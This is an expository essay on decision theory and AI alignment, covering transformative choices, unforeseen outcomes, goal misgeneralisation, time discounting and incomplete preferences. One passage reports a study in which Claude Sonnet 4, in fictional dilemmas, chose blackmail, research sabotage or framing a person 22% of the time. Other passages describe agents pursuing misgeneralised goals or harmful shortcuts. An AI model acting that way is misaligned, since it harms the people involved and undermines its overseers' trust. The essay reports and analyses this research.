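Paul calls an experience of this kind *epistemically transformative*, because it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise. Even a small experience can qualify, and *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) uses the example of tasting Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite can't evaluate it by imagining the taste. Parenthood differs in that people can't try a small amount of it first, as they can with Vegemite.

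An experience can also be *personally transformative*, meaning that it changes what a person values and how much (Pettigrew 2017, *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*). Someone who loves parties may have a child and come to prefer an evening of board games at home. Before having the child, they don't know how much they would enjoy being a parent, or whether to judge it by their present values or the ones they would have as a parent.

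The step from 3 to 4 is open to doubt. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. For example, someone who has never broken a leg doesn't know exactly how it feels, but can be confident that they would hate it. According to Villiger, Paul's view allows for some exceptions. The dispute is then over whether people can judge the value of parenthood in advance, as they can with a broken leg, or have to experience it first, as with Vegemite.

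Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience will feel like depends only on facts about the experience that anyone can look up and facts about the person who will have it. If so, the feeling can be predicted in principle, but people may still be unable to predict it. Someone could know the chemistry of Vegemite and a good deal about their own tongue and still be surprised by the taste. To choose, though, they need only predict how much they would like it, and a rough prediction may be enough.

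Villiger points out a difficulty with the obvious way to make such a prediction, which is to ask people who have had children. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can't interpret someone else's report that parenthood has a utility of 80 unless we can convert their scale to ours. For that we would need two outcomes whose places on both scales we knew, much as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit once we know where water freezes and boils on each. Nobody seems to have found such outcomes. Parents could instead say whether they "like" or "extremely like" being parents, but they may not all mean the same thing by these words, and how much they like it is only part of its value. Paul has a different objection, that an average of other people's answers doesn't reflect the values of the person choosing.

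### Probabilities for one's own utilities

Pettigrew's reply keeps the standard theory by treating an agent's own utilities as further facts the agent is uncertain about. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk* (2023) explains that a "state of the world" then specifies both what the world is like and how much the person values each outcome. If the buyer thinks living downtown is equally likely to have a utility of 10 or –4, its expected utility is 3, which the buyer can compare with the utility of staying put.

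The reply works well for an agent that maximises expected utility, but less well for one that gives extra weight to bad results. *Transformative experiences and choosing when you don't know what you value* (2023) gives an example in which a person isn't sure which of two utility functions is theirs. On the second function, the value of parenthood also depends on whether a circumstance turns out as A or B. All four combinations of utility function and circumstance are equally likely.

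| | First function, A | First function, B | Second function, A | Second function, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent | 1 | 1 | 25 | –7 |

The expected utility of becoming a parent is 5, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose it. A risk-averse person might instead start from the worst result and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting it. Parenthood would then be worth 1 if they knew that the first function was theirs, and –7 + (1/2)² × 32, which is also 1, if they knew that the second was. But while they don't know which function is theirs, it is worth –7 + (3/4)² × 8 + (1/4)² × 24, or –1. They therefore remain child-free, although they know that they would choose parenthood if they learned which function was theirs. Someone who finds this absurd has to reject either this attitude to risk or Pettigrew's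 way of setting up the choice.

*The value of risk in transformative experience* questions whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can correctly measure the value of a transformative choice. Someone who chooses to be transformed risks regretting it or becoming a person they now find morally objectionable. If such risks are part of what makes the choice good or bad, the method will mismeasure its value, because it starts by valuing outcomes that the agent would get for certain. One could try to include the risk in the description of the outcome, but an outcome that includes a risk of regret is not one that anybody could get for certain.

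The person also needs a basis for the probabilities, which was Bradley and Drechsler's worry about this approach. If several guesses at the probabilities seem reasonable, the person may do better to admit that they haven't ranked the two lives.

The probabilities also don't determine whether a person should choose by their present utilities or by the ones they will acquire. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* compares this choice to dividing resources between different people, which also requires comparing values across minds that have no access to one another.

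### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul suggests that a person can ask whether they want to find out what parenthood is like, instead of how good it would be. They may value discovering this, and who they would become, even if they turn out not to enjoy it. They can evaluate now whether they want that discovery, and this gives them a reason of their own, which a survey of other parents doesn't.

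But wanting to discover something new doesn't help an agent choose between discoveries. Having a child, joining a monastery and emigrating to a country whose language one doesn't speak would each reveal something. A person who can do only one of these needs to know which discovery is worth most, and it is hard to see how they could judge that without some idea of what they would find. The house buyer has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a wish to live somewhere new would count against its present home but wouldn't help it choose between the other two.

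### What AI advice can add

People increasingly take such questions to AI systems. Villiger considers how much these systems could help if they were unbiased and drew the right conclusions from all the available data. He thinks they help a good deal with familiar choices. A film service, for example, can predict which film a viewer will like from what that viewer has watched. Prediction gets harder as the options become less alike, since few people leave records of choosing between watching a film and cleaning the bathroom. A prediction can also be accurate for the wrong reason, because people tend to like things more as they see more of them. A service that keeps recommending one type of film may therefore bring its viewers' tastes into line with its predictions.

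Villiger considers whether a "personalised patient preference predictor" could help with the choice to become a parent. Earp and colleagues proposed this system in 2024 to help decide on treatment for patients who can't speak for themselves. It would draw on a patient's emails and social media posts as well as on data about other people. Applied to parenthood, it might track how often someone watches videos of babies. But this is evidence only when combined with a generalisation drawn from other people, for example that those who watch more of these videos enjoy parenthood more. The system could instead use a pattern in the person's own life, for example that they usually enjoy what they write about warmly, but that pattern comes from experiences unlike parenthood. Villiger concludes that the prediction rests either on other people's values about parenthood or on the person's own values about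 something else.

He also considers a "digital twin", a language model trained to imitate the person and then altered to imitate them as a parent. He doubts that talking to it would be better than talking to a real parent who used to be similar to the person.

The dilemma is convincing if the values that guide a choice must be one's own in Paul's sense. But someone who mainly wants to avoid a miserable decade may not care where an accurate forecast comes from, just as they don't care whose observations went into a weather forecast. Villiger also argues, without relying on that condition, that even a perfect forecast of how parenthood would change someone's values wouldn't settle how much weight to give the new values against the old. If both sets of values would recommend the same choice, though, the forecast may be all that person needs.

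### Outcomes the agent has not thought of

Paul's would-be parent at least knows that parenthood is possible. *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems* notes that the standard theory lets an agent be uncertain about which state of the world is actual, but not about which states or consequences are possible. Savage's cook, for example, knows that the sixth egg is either rotten or good. A third possibility that had never occurred to the cook would have no probability or utility.

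The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such discoveries in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it must take some probability away from the old ones, and the rule is that it should do so in proportion. For any two old possibilities A and B that had some probability,

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

Suppose the buyer believes that the village will either stay as it is, with probability 0.75, or get a large housing estate, with probability 0.25. Then the buyer hears that planes may start flying over the village. If it gives this a probability of 0.2, the other two probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.2, and the first outcome is still three times as likely as the second.

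The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 or how bad the planes would be. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent's preferences among gambles on the old outcomes stay the same, so the old utilities carry over. Suppose the village house has utility 1 if the village stays as it is and 0.4 if the estate goes up, and the buyer's present home has utility 0.7. Before hearing about the planes, the buyer gave the village house an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.85, and so wanted to move. Now, if x is the utility of living under the planes, the house's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2x, or 0.68 + 0.2x. The buyer should still move if x is above 0.1 and stay if it is below. The buyer's old preferences don't imply either answer, and x could even be negative, since the planes might be worse than anything the buyer had considered. The buyer has to form a new preference and then measure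 it with gambles like any other.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss the rule and its limits in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), arguing that a discovery can change how the old possibilities compare. Suppose the buyer expected an estate mainly because it had seen surveyors in a field. Once it learns that surveyors also come to plan flight paths, the sighting is weaker evidence for an estate, and "no estate" should become more likely relative to "estate". A defender of the rule can answer that "no estate" now covers a case the buyer had not thought of, so it isn't the same possibility as before. This answer preserves the rule, but the rule then applies to fewer of the comparisons the buyer cares about.

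Steele and Stefánsson also consider an agent that suspects it has overlooked something but can't say what. The agent can add a catch-all outcome, "something I haven't thought of", and estimate its probability and utility from how often similar choices have brought surprises and how welcome those surprises were. If two of the buyer's last four moves brought an unpleasant surprise, the buyer has some basis for expecting another. The estimate is rough, because the catch-all covers outcomes as different as a leaking roof and a delightful neighbour. The catch-all matters most when the options differ in how likely they are to bring surprises, or in how easily the agent can undo them. Renting in the village for a year may be worth the extra cost even if the buyer can't name anything that might go wrong there.

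AI advice may help more with choosing a restaurant in a new city than with deciding whether to become a parent. Villiger notes that a system can list options and consequences that a person would have missed. The diner might learn, for example, that shellfish can cause an allergic reaction and that this affects roughly 3% of people, but would still have to decide how much that risk matters.

### A reward function on unfamiliar ground

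Programs face the same problem. A designer gives a program a reward function, a kind of utility function that assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the program tries to get the highest total it can. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a designer who has only dirt and grass in mind and writes a reward function that sends a robot along dirt paths to its target. The function works well until the robot goes somewhere with lava. Because the designer never considered lava and set no penalty for it, the robot takes a short cut across it.

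The designer had no view about lava, but the robot still ranks every route, because leaving out a penalty for lava has the same effect as setting it to zero. A human adviser with the same instructions might have asked the designer about lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested treating the written function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a complete statement of it. The robot considers many possible "true" reward functions and assumes that the designer probably wrote something that gave good results on the original terrain:

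P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned on the original terrain by following the written function)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing the function. The formula makes it unlikely that the designer prefers grass to dirt, since the written function would then have done badly. But the original terrain had no lava, so true functions on which lava is disastrous, harmless or desirable all fit equally well. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava and avoids it if it plans cautiously.

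This restores the gap that the written function had hidden. But the same caution would keep the robot off a safe bridge that the designer had not thought of. The approach also requires the robot to recognise that lava is not an unusual kind of dirt, and to have a familiar route available.

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

A program can pursue the wrong goal even if the designer's reward function is correct, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the program had received a reward if and only if it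 collected the coin, so the reward was correct.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two more of these experiments. In one, a program that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. In the other, programs trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to collect keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the programs collected all the keys, although only half were useful.

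Nothing in the first program's training distinguished the coin from the end of the level, so it is hard to say that the program wanted the wrong thing. Only a new situation can separate the two, as with the drinker who might be choosing coffee for its taste or its red cup.

Designers can look for such situations in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training often fails to do so. Suppose a program can score between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in a thousand. A program that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Because training is never perfect, it may well stop at such a program. If the cheese is nearly always away from the corner once the program is in use, the loss can be large.

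Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the program has the most *regret*, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score in that maze. An opponent that picks mazes to maximise regret will keep moving the cheese out of the corner until the program learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a program's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its average score on any mixture of these mazes will be within that margin of the best possible. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. The proof assumes that the designers can generate the situations that reveal a wrong goal and that the reward is correct in them. These assumptions are reasonable for cheese in a maze, but the method would not have helped with lava, because the designer had not worked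 out what to reward there.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which objects programs prefer when training hasn't required them to rank those objects. They trained 108 programs to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained 12 of these on a single object, and the other 96 on one object and then a second. They then tested each program in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs in all, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

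The programs nonetheless ranked them fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that the chance of a program choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

Scores fitted on three-quarters of the pairs were right 89.73% of the time when used to predict which object the program would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The scores could not have predicted the choices so well if the choices had contained many cycles.

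The rankings came from accidents of training. Shape mattered more than colour, and the programs liked crosses most. A preference from the first round of training often survived the second, and swapping the two rounds could change the final ranking considerably. The programs were small and the setting deliberately simple, but the result bears on the argument over completeness. An agent can have a nearly transitive ranking of outcomes it has never met, and an observer can even predict that ranking, although nobody chose it or has any reason to endorse it.

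### Extending preferences by their reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally against what they call the preferentist approach to making AI systems act as people want. This approach assumes that people's choices reveal a utility function, that a rational machine maximises expected utility, and that a well-behaved one satisfies its user's preferences, or some total of everybody's. One of their objections is that a list of comparisons between outcomes gives almost no guidance in a new choice. They argue that unless we know *why* someone prefers one option to another, we are unlikely to predict how that person's preferences extend to new options in ways the person would endorse.

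They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, such as beauty or helpfulness. Then they weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally they choose. A list of observable features could not replace these standards. To judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it, and we can do this even in situations unlike any we have seen. As a simple example, the buyer could foresee its disappointment at the closed cafés in the quiet centre only by knowing what it wanted the centre for.

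Language models seem to have difficulty with this kind of extension. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models could follow unstated preferences that had the same underlying reasons as preferences users had stated. For example, someone who complains that a beach was too noisy would probably not enjoy a crowded bar. Reminding the models to consider the user's preferences helped. With the reminder, some models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored higher on unstated preferences than they had on stated ones without it. Others still scored lower. This suggests that part of the difficulty, at least for some models, is that they fail to apply reasons they are able to use.

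*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic researchers on the company's Claude models, provides more direct evidence. The researchers used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

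Those examples closely resembled the test, so they show little about new situations. In a second, more informative set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave considered advice, while the model itself had nothing to decide. This set worked as well as the best of the dilemma sets with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19%.

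The results support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' claim, with some reservations. Anthropic was testing its own models, and a rewritten answer may be better in ways unrelated to its reasons. The explanations were also part of the text addressed to the user, so they don't show that a trained model acts well *because* of the reasons it gives. And nobody at Anthropic doubted that blackmail was wrong, so the training extended a settled judgment to new cases, which is easier than forming a judgment where none exists.

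Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than the user's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. A role can offer guidance where no one has stated a preference, since we can ask what a good assistant would do about lava even if its employer never mentioned it. That question is easy to answer because lava threatens the robot, which designers already care about. But if an outcome matters in a way that nothing has mattered before, as Paul thinks a first child does, an agent can't learn its value in advance from a role or a list of reasons.

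## How should near and distant consequences be weighed?

An agent has to decide how much later years count, even if it can foresee exactly how good each year of its life will be. Suppose the house buyer can score how much it would enjoy each year in two of the houses, leaving price aside. It expects to enjoy the downtown house more for the first five years, while it still goes out in the evenings, and the village house more after that.

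| | Each of years 1–5 | Each of years 6–20 | Total if all years count equally | Total at 3% a year | Total at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown house | 8 | 4 | 100 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Village house | 4 | 6 | 110 | 82.5 | 69.4 |

In the last two columns, each year counts for less than the year before. The buyer should choose the village house at a discount rate of 3% and the downtown house at 5%, and the better choice switches at about 4.3%. The facts about the houses don't determine which rate the buyer should use.

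### One rate for every delay

The totals come from a formula that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937:

total = Σ (utility in year k) / (1 + ρ)ᵏ

Here k is the number of years from now, and ρ is the discount rate. The higher the rate, the less the future counts. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the ideas that ρ replaced. In 1834 John Rae had explained people's thrift by their concern for their heirs, their self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure. Samuelson combined these into ρ. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as the formula implies, and denied that the formula showed what was good for them. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fiévet, 2022), Samuelson mainly wanted a way to measure utility. Economists adopted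 the formula anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

An advantage of the formula is that it keeps plans consistent. If one reward comes in year 10 and another in year 11, the weight on the second is always 1 / (1 + ρ) times the weight on the first, whether the agent compares them today, in five years or in year 10. As time passes, both rewards gain value in the same proportion, so their order never changes. Consistency also requires the agent to keep the same rate throughout its life. Someone who discounts everything at 3% this year and 10% next year may well abandon this year's plans.

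### How a plan comes undone

Many people seem to discount the first days of a delay steeply and later days much less. Psychologists often describe this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, with a formula such as

value = amount / (1 + 0.2 × days)

The 0.2 measures how impatient the person is. Suppose someone who follows this formula can have $100 on one day or $110 the day after.

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 a day later | Preference |
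|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | indifferent |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | $100 |

A month ahead, the person is willing to wait an extra day to get $110 instead of $100. When the day comes, they take the $100, even though they have learned nothing new and have followed the same formula throughout. An exponential discounter, someone with a constant discount rate, may be just as impatient but would make the same choice in both cases.

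The reversal can cost money. A month ahead, a bank could charge this person $1 to replace the $100 with $110 a day later. When the day of the original payment comes, the bank could offer $100 immediately in exchange for the $110. The person accepts both offers and ends up with the original $100, less the fee. Petersen's rule for agents with gaps in their preferences wouldn't help, because it never tells an agent to act against its present preference, and on that day this person definitely prefers the $100.

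A discount rate that falls with time doesn't always cause reversals. According to Webb, public institutions in the United States use constant discount rates and various European ones use declining rates. If a government ties its rates to calendar dates, say 3% until 2060 and 2% afterwards, the relative weight of any two years stays fixed and its plans remain consistent. The person in the example reverses because the steep part of their discount curve always starts today.

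### How people actually discount

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Researchers have since found the reversal between $100 and $110 in people and a similar one in pigeons. But as Frederick and colleagues point out, the studies they cite for this pattern asked about both pairs of dates at the same time. Researchers have therefore mostly inferred that people will change their minds when the day arrives.

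The rate also depends on factors the formula leaves out. Thaler's participants discounted $15 at 139% over a year but $3,000 at 29%. In another experiment, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to get it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. Even if the buyer has one discount rate for its whole life, asking about money is evidently a poor way to find that rate.

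*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) is the widest survey of these patterns, covering hypothetical choices by 13,629 people in 61 countries. Some preference for money now appeared in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one departure from the standard formula. The most common, at 40%, was discounting gains more steeply than losses. The reversal towards the nearer reward was less common. Discounting was stronger where inequality was greater and inflation very high. This stronger discounting may be good sense rather than impatience, since someone who expects prices to double by next year has a reason to take the money now.

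Money may also be a poor measure of impatience, because a person who receives $100 today needn't spend it today. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* pools 86 studies that used a simpler model, in which any delayed reward loses a fixed fraction of its value before ordinary discounting. Corrected for selective reporting, the paper estimates that delayed money keeps 94% of its value after this initial loss, and other delayed rewards keep 75%. At 94%, $110 tomorrow is worth about $103 now, so the average participant would choose it over $100 today. At 75%, a treat worth 110 tomorrow is worth only about 83 now, so the same person would choose a treat worth 100 today.

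Some hyperbolic discounting may come from bad arithmetic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked 500 people to value delayed payments and also immediate payments described awkwardly, such as $50 that shrinks by 4% twelve times. That payment is worth $30.64 today, however patient the person is. People still undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, which produces the hyperbolic curve without any delay. Those who made larger errors on these sums also tended to discount real delays more hyperbolically. In a separate experiment, people who were confident in their choices discounted almost exponentially.

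This evidence undermines the curve more than the reversal. A person choosing between today and tomorrow, and between day 30 and day 31, faces a one-day gap both times. Enke and colleagues themselves recommend such comparisons because difficulty doesn't distort them in the same way. So some people probably favour the present, but by less than the early studies implied, and more for pleasures than for cash.

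### Whose preference is it?

The person in the example prefers the $110 from thirty days ahead until six days ahead. With five days to go they are indifferent, and after that they prefer the $100. To say which option this person prefers, we have to decide whether to go by their earlier or later preference.

Sometimes the later preference is better informed. A person whose rent has come due, for example, knows something they didn't know a month ago. Other times one of the two answers is a mistake, and the person will withdraw it once they see both side by side, as some participants did with their prices for gambles.

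It is hard to choose between the earlier and later preferences when the person has learned nothing new and retracts neither. In favor of the earlier preference, the person formed it when neither sum was close enough to tempt them, and held it for longer. But patience was easy a month ahead because, in a sense, someone else would do the waiting, so the later self can fairly ask why it should defer to the earlier judgment.

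It may help to find out whether the person wants to be bound. Someone who asks the bank in advance not to pay out before day 31, and is still glad of this on day 30, endorses the earlier preference even while tempted to take the $100 that day, whereas someone who resents the arrangement on day 30 does not. If all the person can say for taking the $100 on day 30 is that it comes sooner, the earlier preference seems to deserve more weight, unless closeness is itself a reason, which people have long disputed.

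### Is it ever right to favour the near?

In an article on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey (1928) assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. He regarded discounting them as ethically indefensible and attributed the habit to a weak imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou had made a similar diagnosis in 1920, comparing the habit to a defect of eyesight that makes future pleasures look small. On this view, a buyer makes an error if it gives its twentieth year less weight merely because that year is far off.

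The philosopher Derek Parfit extended the objection to harm done to others. In his example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it a hundred years later. The delay doesn't make the injury less bad, but at a discount rate of 5% a year, one injury today would count as much as 131 injuries a century from now. The usual reasons for discounting are that later effects are often less certain and that later people may be richer. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that we should instead adjust directly for uncertainty and wealth, neither of which changes at a fixed percentage a year.

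Parfit also made what Frederick and colleagues consider the most compelling argument for caring less about one's own distant future. He held that no unchanging self persists through a life. Shared hopes, plans, loves and ideals connect a person to their later self, and fewer of these survive as the years pass. If this connection is why we care specially about our own future, it can't be irrational to care less as the connection weakens.

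This gives the buyer a reason to discount its twentieth year, but not at a constant rate, since people change quickly in some periods and hardly at all in others. If the house's owner in twenty years is rather like another person, the buyer may have less self-interested reason to look after them, but more of the kind of reason it has not to harm a stranger. The idea has so far done poorly as a description of why people discount. In the one study that Frederick and colleagues knew of, people who expected to change more didn't discount money more steeply.

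Another defence of discounting the interests of future generations is that we may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those close to us. Parents favour their children over strangers, and perhaps a generation may favour its grandchildren over people in the year 2300. But we have no ties to anyone in either 2300 or 2400, so this defence doesn't justify a constant discount rate, which gives people in 2400 less weight than people in 2300.

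The other defence is that giving equal weight to the future requires too much sacrifice from people alive today. William Nordhaus, an American economist, imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern* quotes him as saying that, with almost no discounting, it would be worth giving up 15% of the world's consumption today, or about $7 trillion, to remove it. Nordhaus finds this absurd. The result depends on adding up a small loss over an endless future, since at a rate of 0.1% the years after 2200 together count for as much as about 800 present ones. A defender of near-zero rates can reply that a loss to everyone who will ever live after 2200 is not small, and that our intuition about it fails because we picture a single year. Still, it is an objection to a theory that it could require nearly unlimited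 sacrifice from whoever happens to live first, and one can take this objection seriously without thinking that later people matter less.

### The climate dispute

Nordhaus was replying to a review of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern had led for the British government. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes his charge that its radical conclusions came from "an extreme assumption about discounting". Both men's rates fit a rule named after Ramsey:

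discount rate = pure time preference + (aversion to inequality × growth)

Pure time preference, the first part of the discount rate, is the rate at which we discount wellbeing just because it comes later. The second part accounts for wealth. If people in 2100 are richer than we are, an extra dollar does them less good. With an aversion to inequality of 1, a dollar counts half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and with an aversion of 2, a quarter as much. Oddly, this means that someone who cares more about inequality will do less for future generations if they expect those generations to be richer.

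Stern set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. With an aversion to inequality of 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate is 1.4%. Nordhaus used a pure time preference of 1.5% and an aversion to inequality of 2, which give a rate of 5.5% if growth is 2%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%, which the same two values give if growth is 1.5%. The table starts from Stern's values and replaces them with Nordhaus's, first one at a time and then together.

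| Change to Stern's values | Discount rate | What $1 million of damage in 100 years counts for today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Growth of 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Aversion to inequality of 2 | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| Pure time preference of 1.5% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| All three | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Growth over the next century is an empirical matter, although nobody can observe it yet. On Stern's approach the other two values are ethical, and they account for most of the gap, so better forecasts alone would leave the two men far apart. A sufficiently pessimistic forecast could still matter a great deal. One philosopher surveyed thought that climate change might make growth negative. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, Stern's ethical values would give a rate of –0.9%, and $1 million of damage in a century would count for about $2.5 million today, because the people who suffered it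 would be poorer than we are.

Nordhaus took his discount rate from what investments earn in the market, so he would not accept that he had simply made different ethical choices. At 5.5%, $4,700 grows to $1 million in a hundred years, so if we spend $249,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage then, we leave our descendants worse off than if we had invested the money for them. This argument is strong if somebody will invest the money and keep it for them for a century, and if money can make up for the damage, but neither is certain. A market rate also reflects how patient today's savers are about their own lives, and doesn't show how much they owe to people who can't take part in the market.

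### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting and received about 200 replies. The median recommended rate for effects more than a century away was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. Most didn't use the Ramsey rule to reach their recommendation. When the researchers put each economist's own values into the rule, the result often differed widely from the rate that economist had recommended, partly because many adjusted for factors the rule leaves out. Uncertainty about growth, for example, is a reason for a lower rate, since extra money would do the most good if the future turned out badly.

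Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers.

| Median answer | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Aversion to inequality | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on ethical rather than market considerations | 70% | 80% |

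Philosophers gave the future more weight in one respect and less in another, and the differences roughly cancelled out. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median values into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, both sets of values implied a cost of around $220 for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 and warming of about 1.4°C by 2100.

The agreement on a 2% discount rate is weaker than it looks. The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91% of philosophers were comfortable with 2%, but that is only ten people, because just 11 of the 29 participants recommended a rate. No philosopher held the median combination of values. Almost half gave no numbers, and many objected in their comments to reducing the question to a few parameters. Among economists, the most common answer on pure time preference was zero, but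 the average was 1.1%. A government that adopts 2% can cite wide support for the rate, but not agreement about what we owe the future.

### A discount factor in a program

Designers who train a program with a reward function usually also set a discount factor, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%, of its full value. Suppose a cleaning robot can earn 1 point now by tipping its dirty water down a drain, but this will cause a flood 500 steps later with a penalty of 100 points. The penalty counts for only about 0.66 points now, so the robot gets a higher discounted total by causing the flood. At a factor of 0.999, the same penalty would count for about 61 points, and the robot would leave the drain alone.

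Because the factor is constant, the robot's plans are as consistent as those of Samuelson's ideal consumer, but that consistency doesn't protect whoever lives downstairs. Designers often choose a factor because it keeps the total reward finite and makes learning easier. Its effect depends on how long each step lasts. 500 steps take about eight minutes if each lasts a second, and more than sixteen months if each lasts a day. An engineer who makes the robot decide ten times a second instead of once, and leaves the factor at 0.99, reduces how far ahead it looks from minutes to seconds, perhaps without meaning to make any judgment about the future.

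## Do language models notice when no preference is determined?

An engineer who leaves a robot's discount factor at 0.99 has ranked a small gain now above avoiding a flood later. Any program that maximises a number ranks outcomes like this, whether or not anyone intended it. A person might instead admit that they couldn't rank the two outcomes. Wang argues that AI agents of the usual design can't do this, because they can't distinguish unranked options from equally good ones. Wang calls this the identification problem.

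### Why a weighted score hides the gap

Suppose the house buyer still thinks two sets of weights on price, centrality and comfort are reasonable, and lets a program choose. The program's designer averages the two sets.

| | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present home | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Downtown house | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Village house | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
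| Village house, $20,000 off | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

With the average weights, the program keeps the present home, but switches to the village house if the broker takes $20,000 off. The buyer has no preference between the two homes at either price, because the two sets of weights still disagree. Any other single set of weights would have the same problem. It either gives one home a higher total or gives both the same total, in which case the smallest discount breaks the tie. The program therefore always acts as if its ranking were complete.

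A program could instead list only the Pareto frontier. Wang objects that options can be on the frontier for different reasons. All three homes are on it, including the downtown house, which comes last under both sets of weights. Two homes between which a buyer was exactly indifferent could be on it too. The frontier therefore doesn't show which pairs the buyer has ranked, which the buyer values equally and which are unranked.

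Another idea is to measure how evenly a program spreads its probability over the options. A program that would choose either of two options half the time seems to have a less settled preference than one that would choose the first 90% of the time. But Wang points out that an even split can also mean that the options are equally good or that the program has too little information.

Wang accepts that older software has the same limitation and few people mind, and that a car moving at speed shouldn't hand every hard choice to its driver. But the problem becomes more serious as programs make a wider range of decisions with less supervision. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree on all the relevant values and agree that no exact set of weights is correct. They have no disagreement to resolve and nothing more to find out. A program with exact weights would still treat as settled some choices that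 all the experts consider open.

### Several scores that must agree

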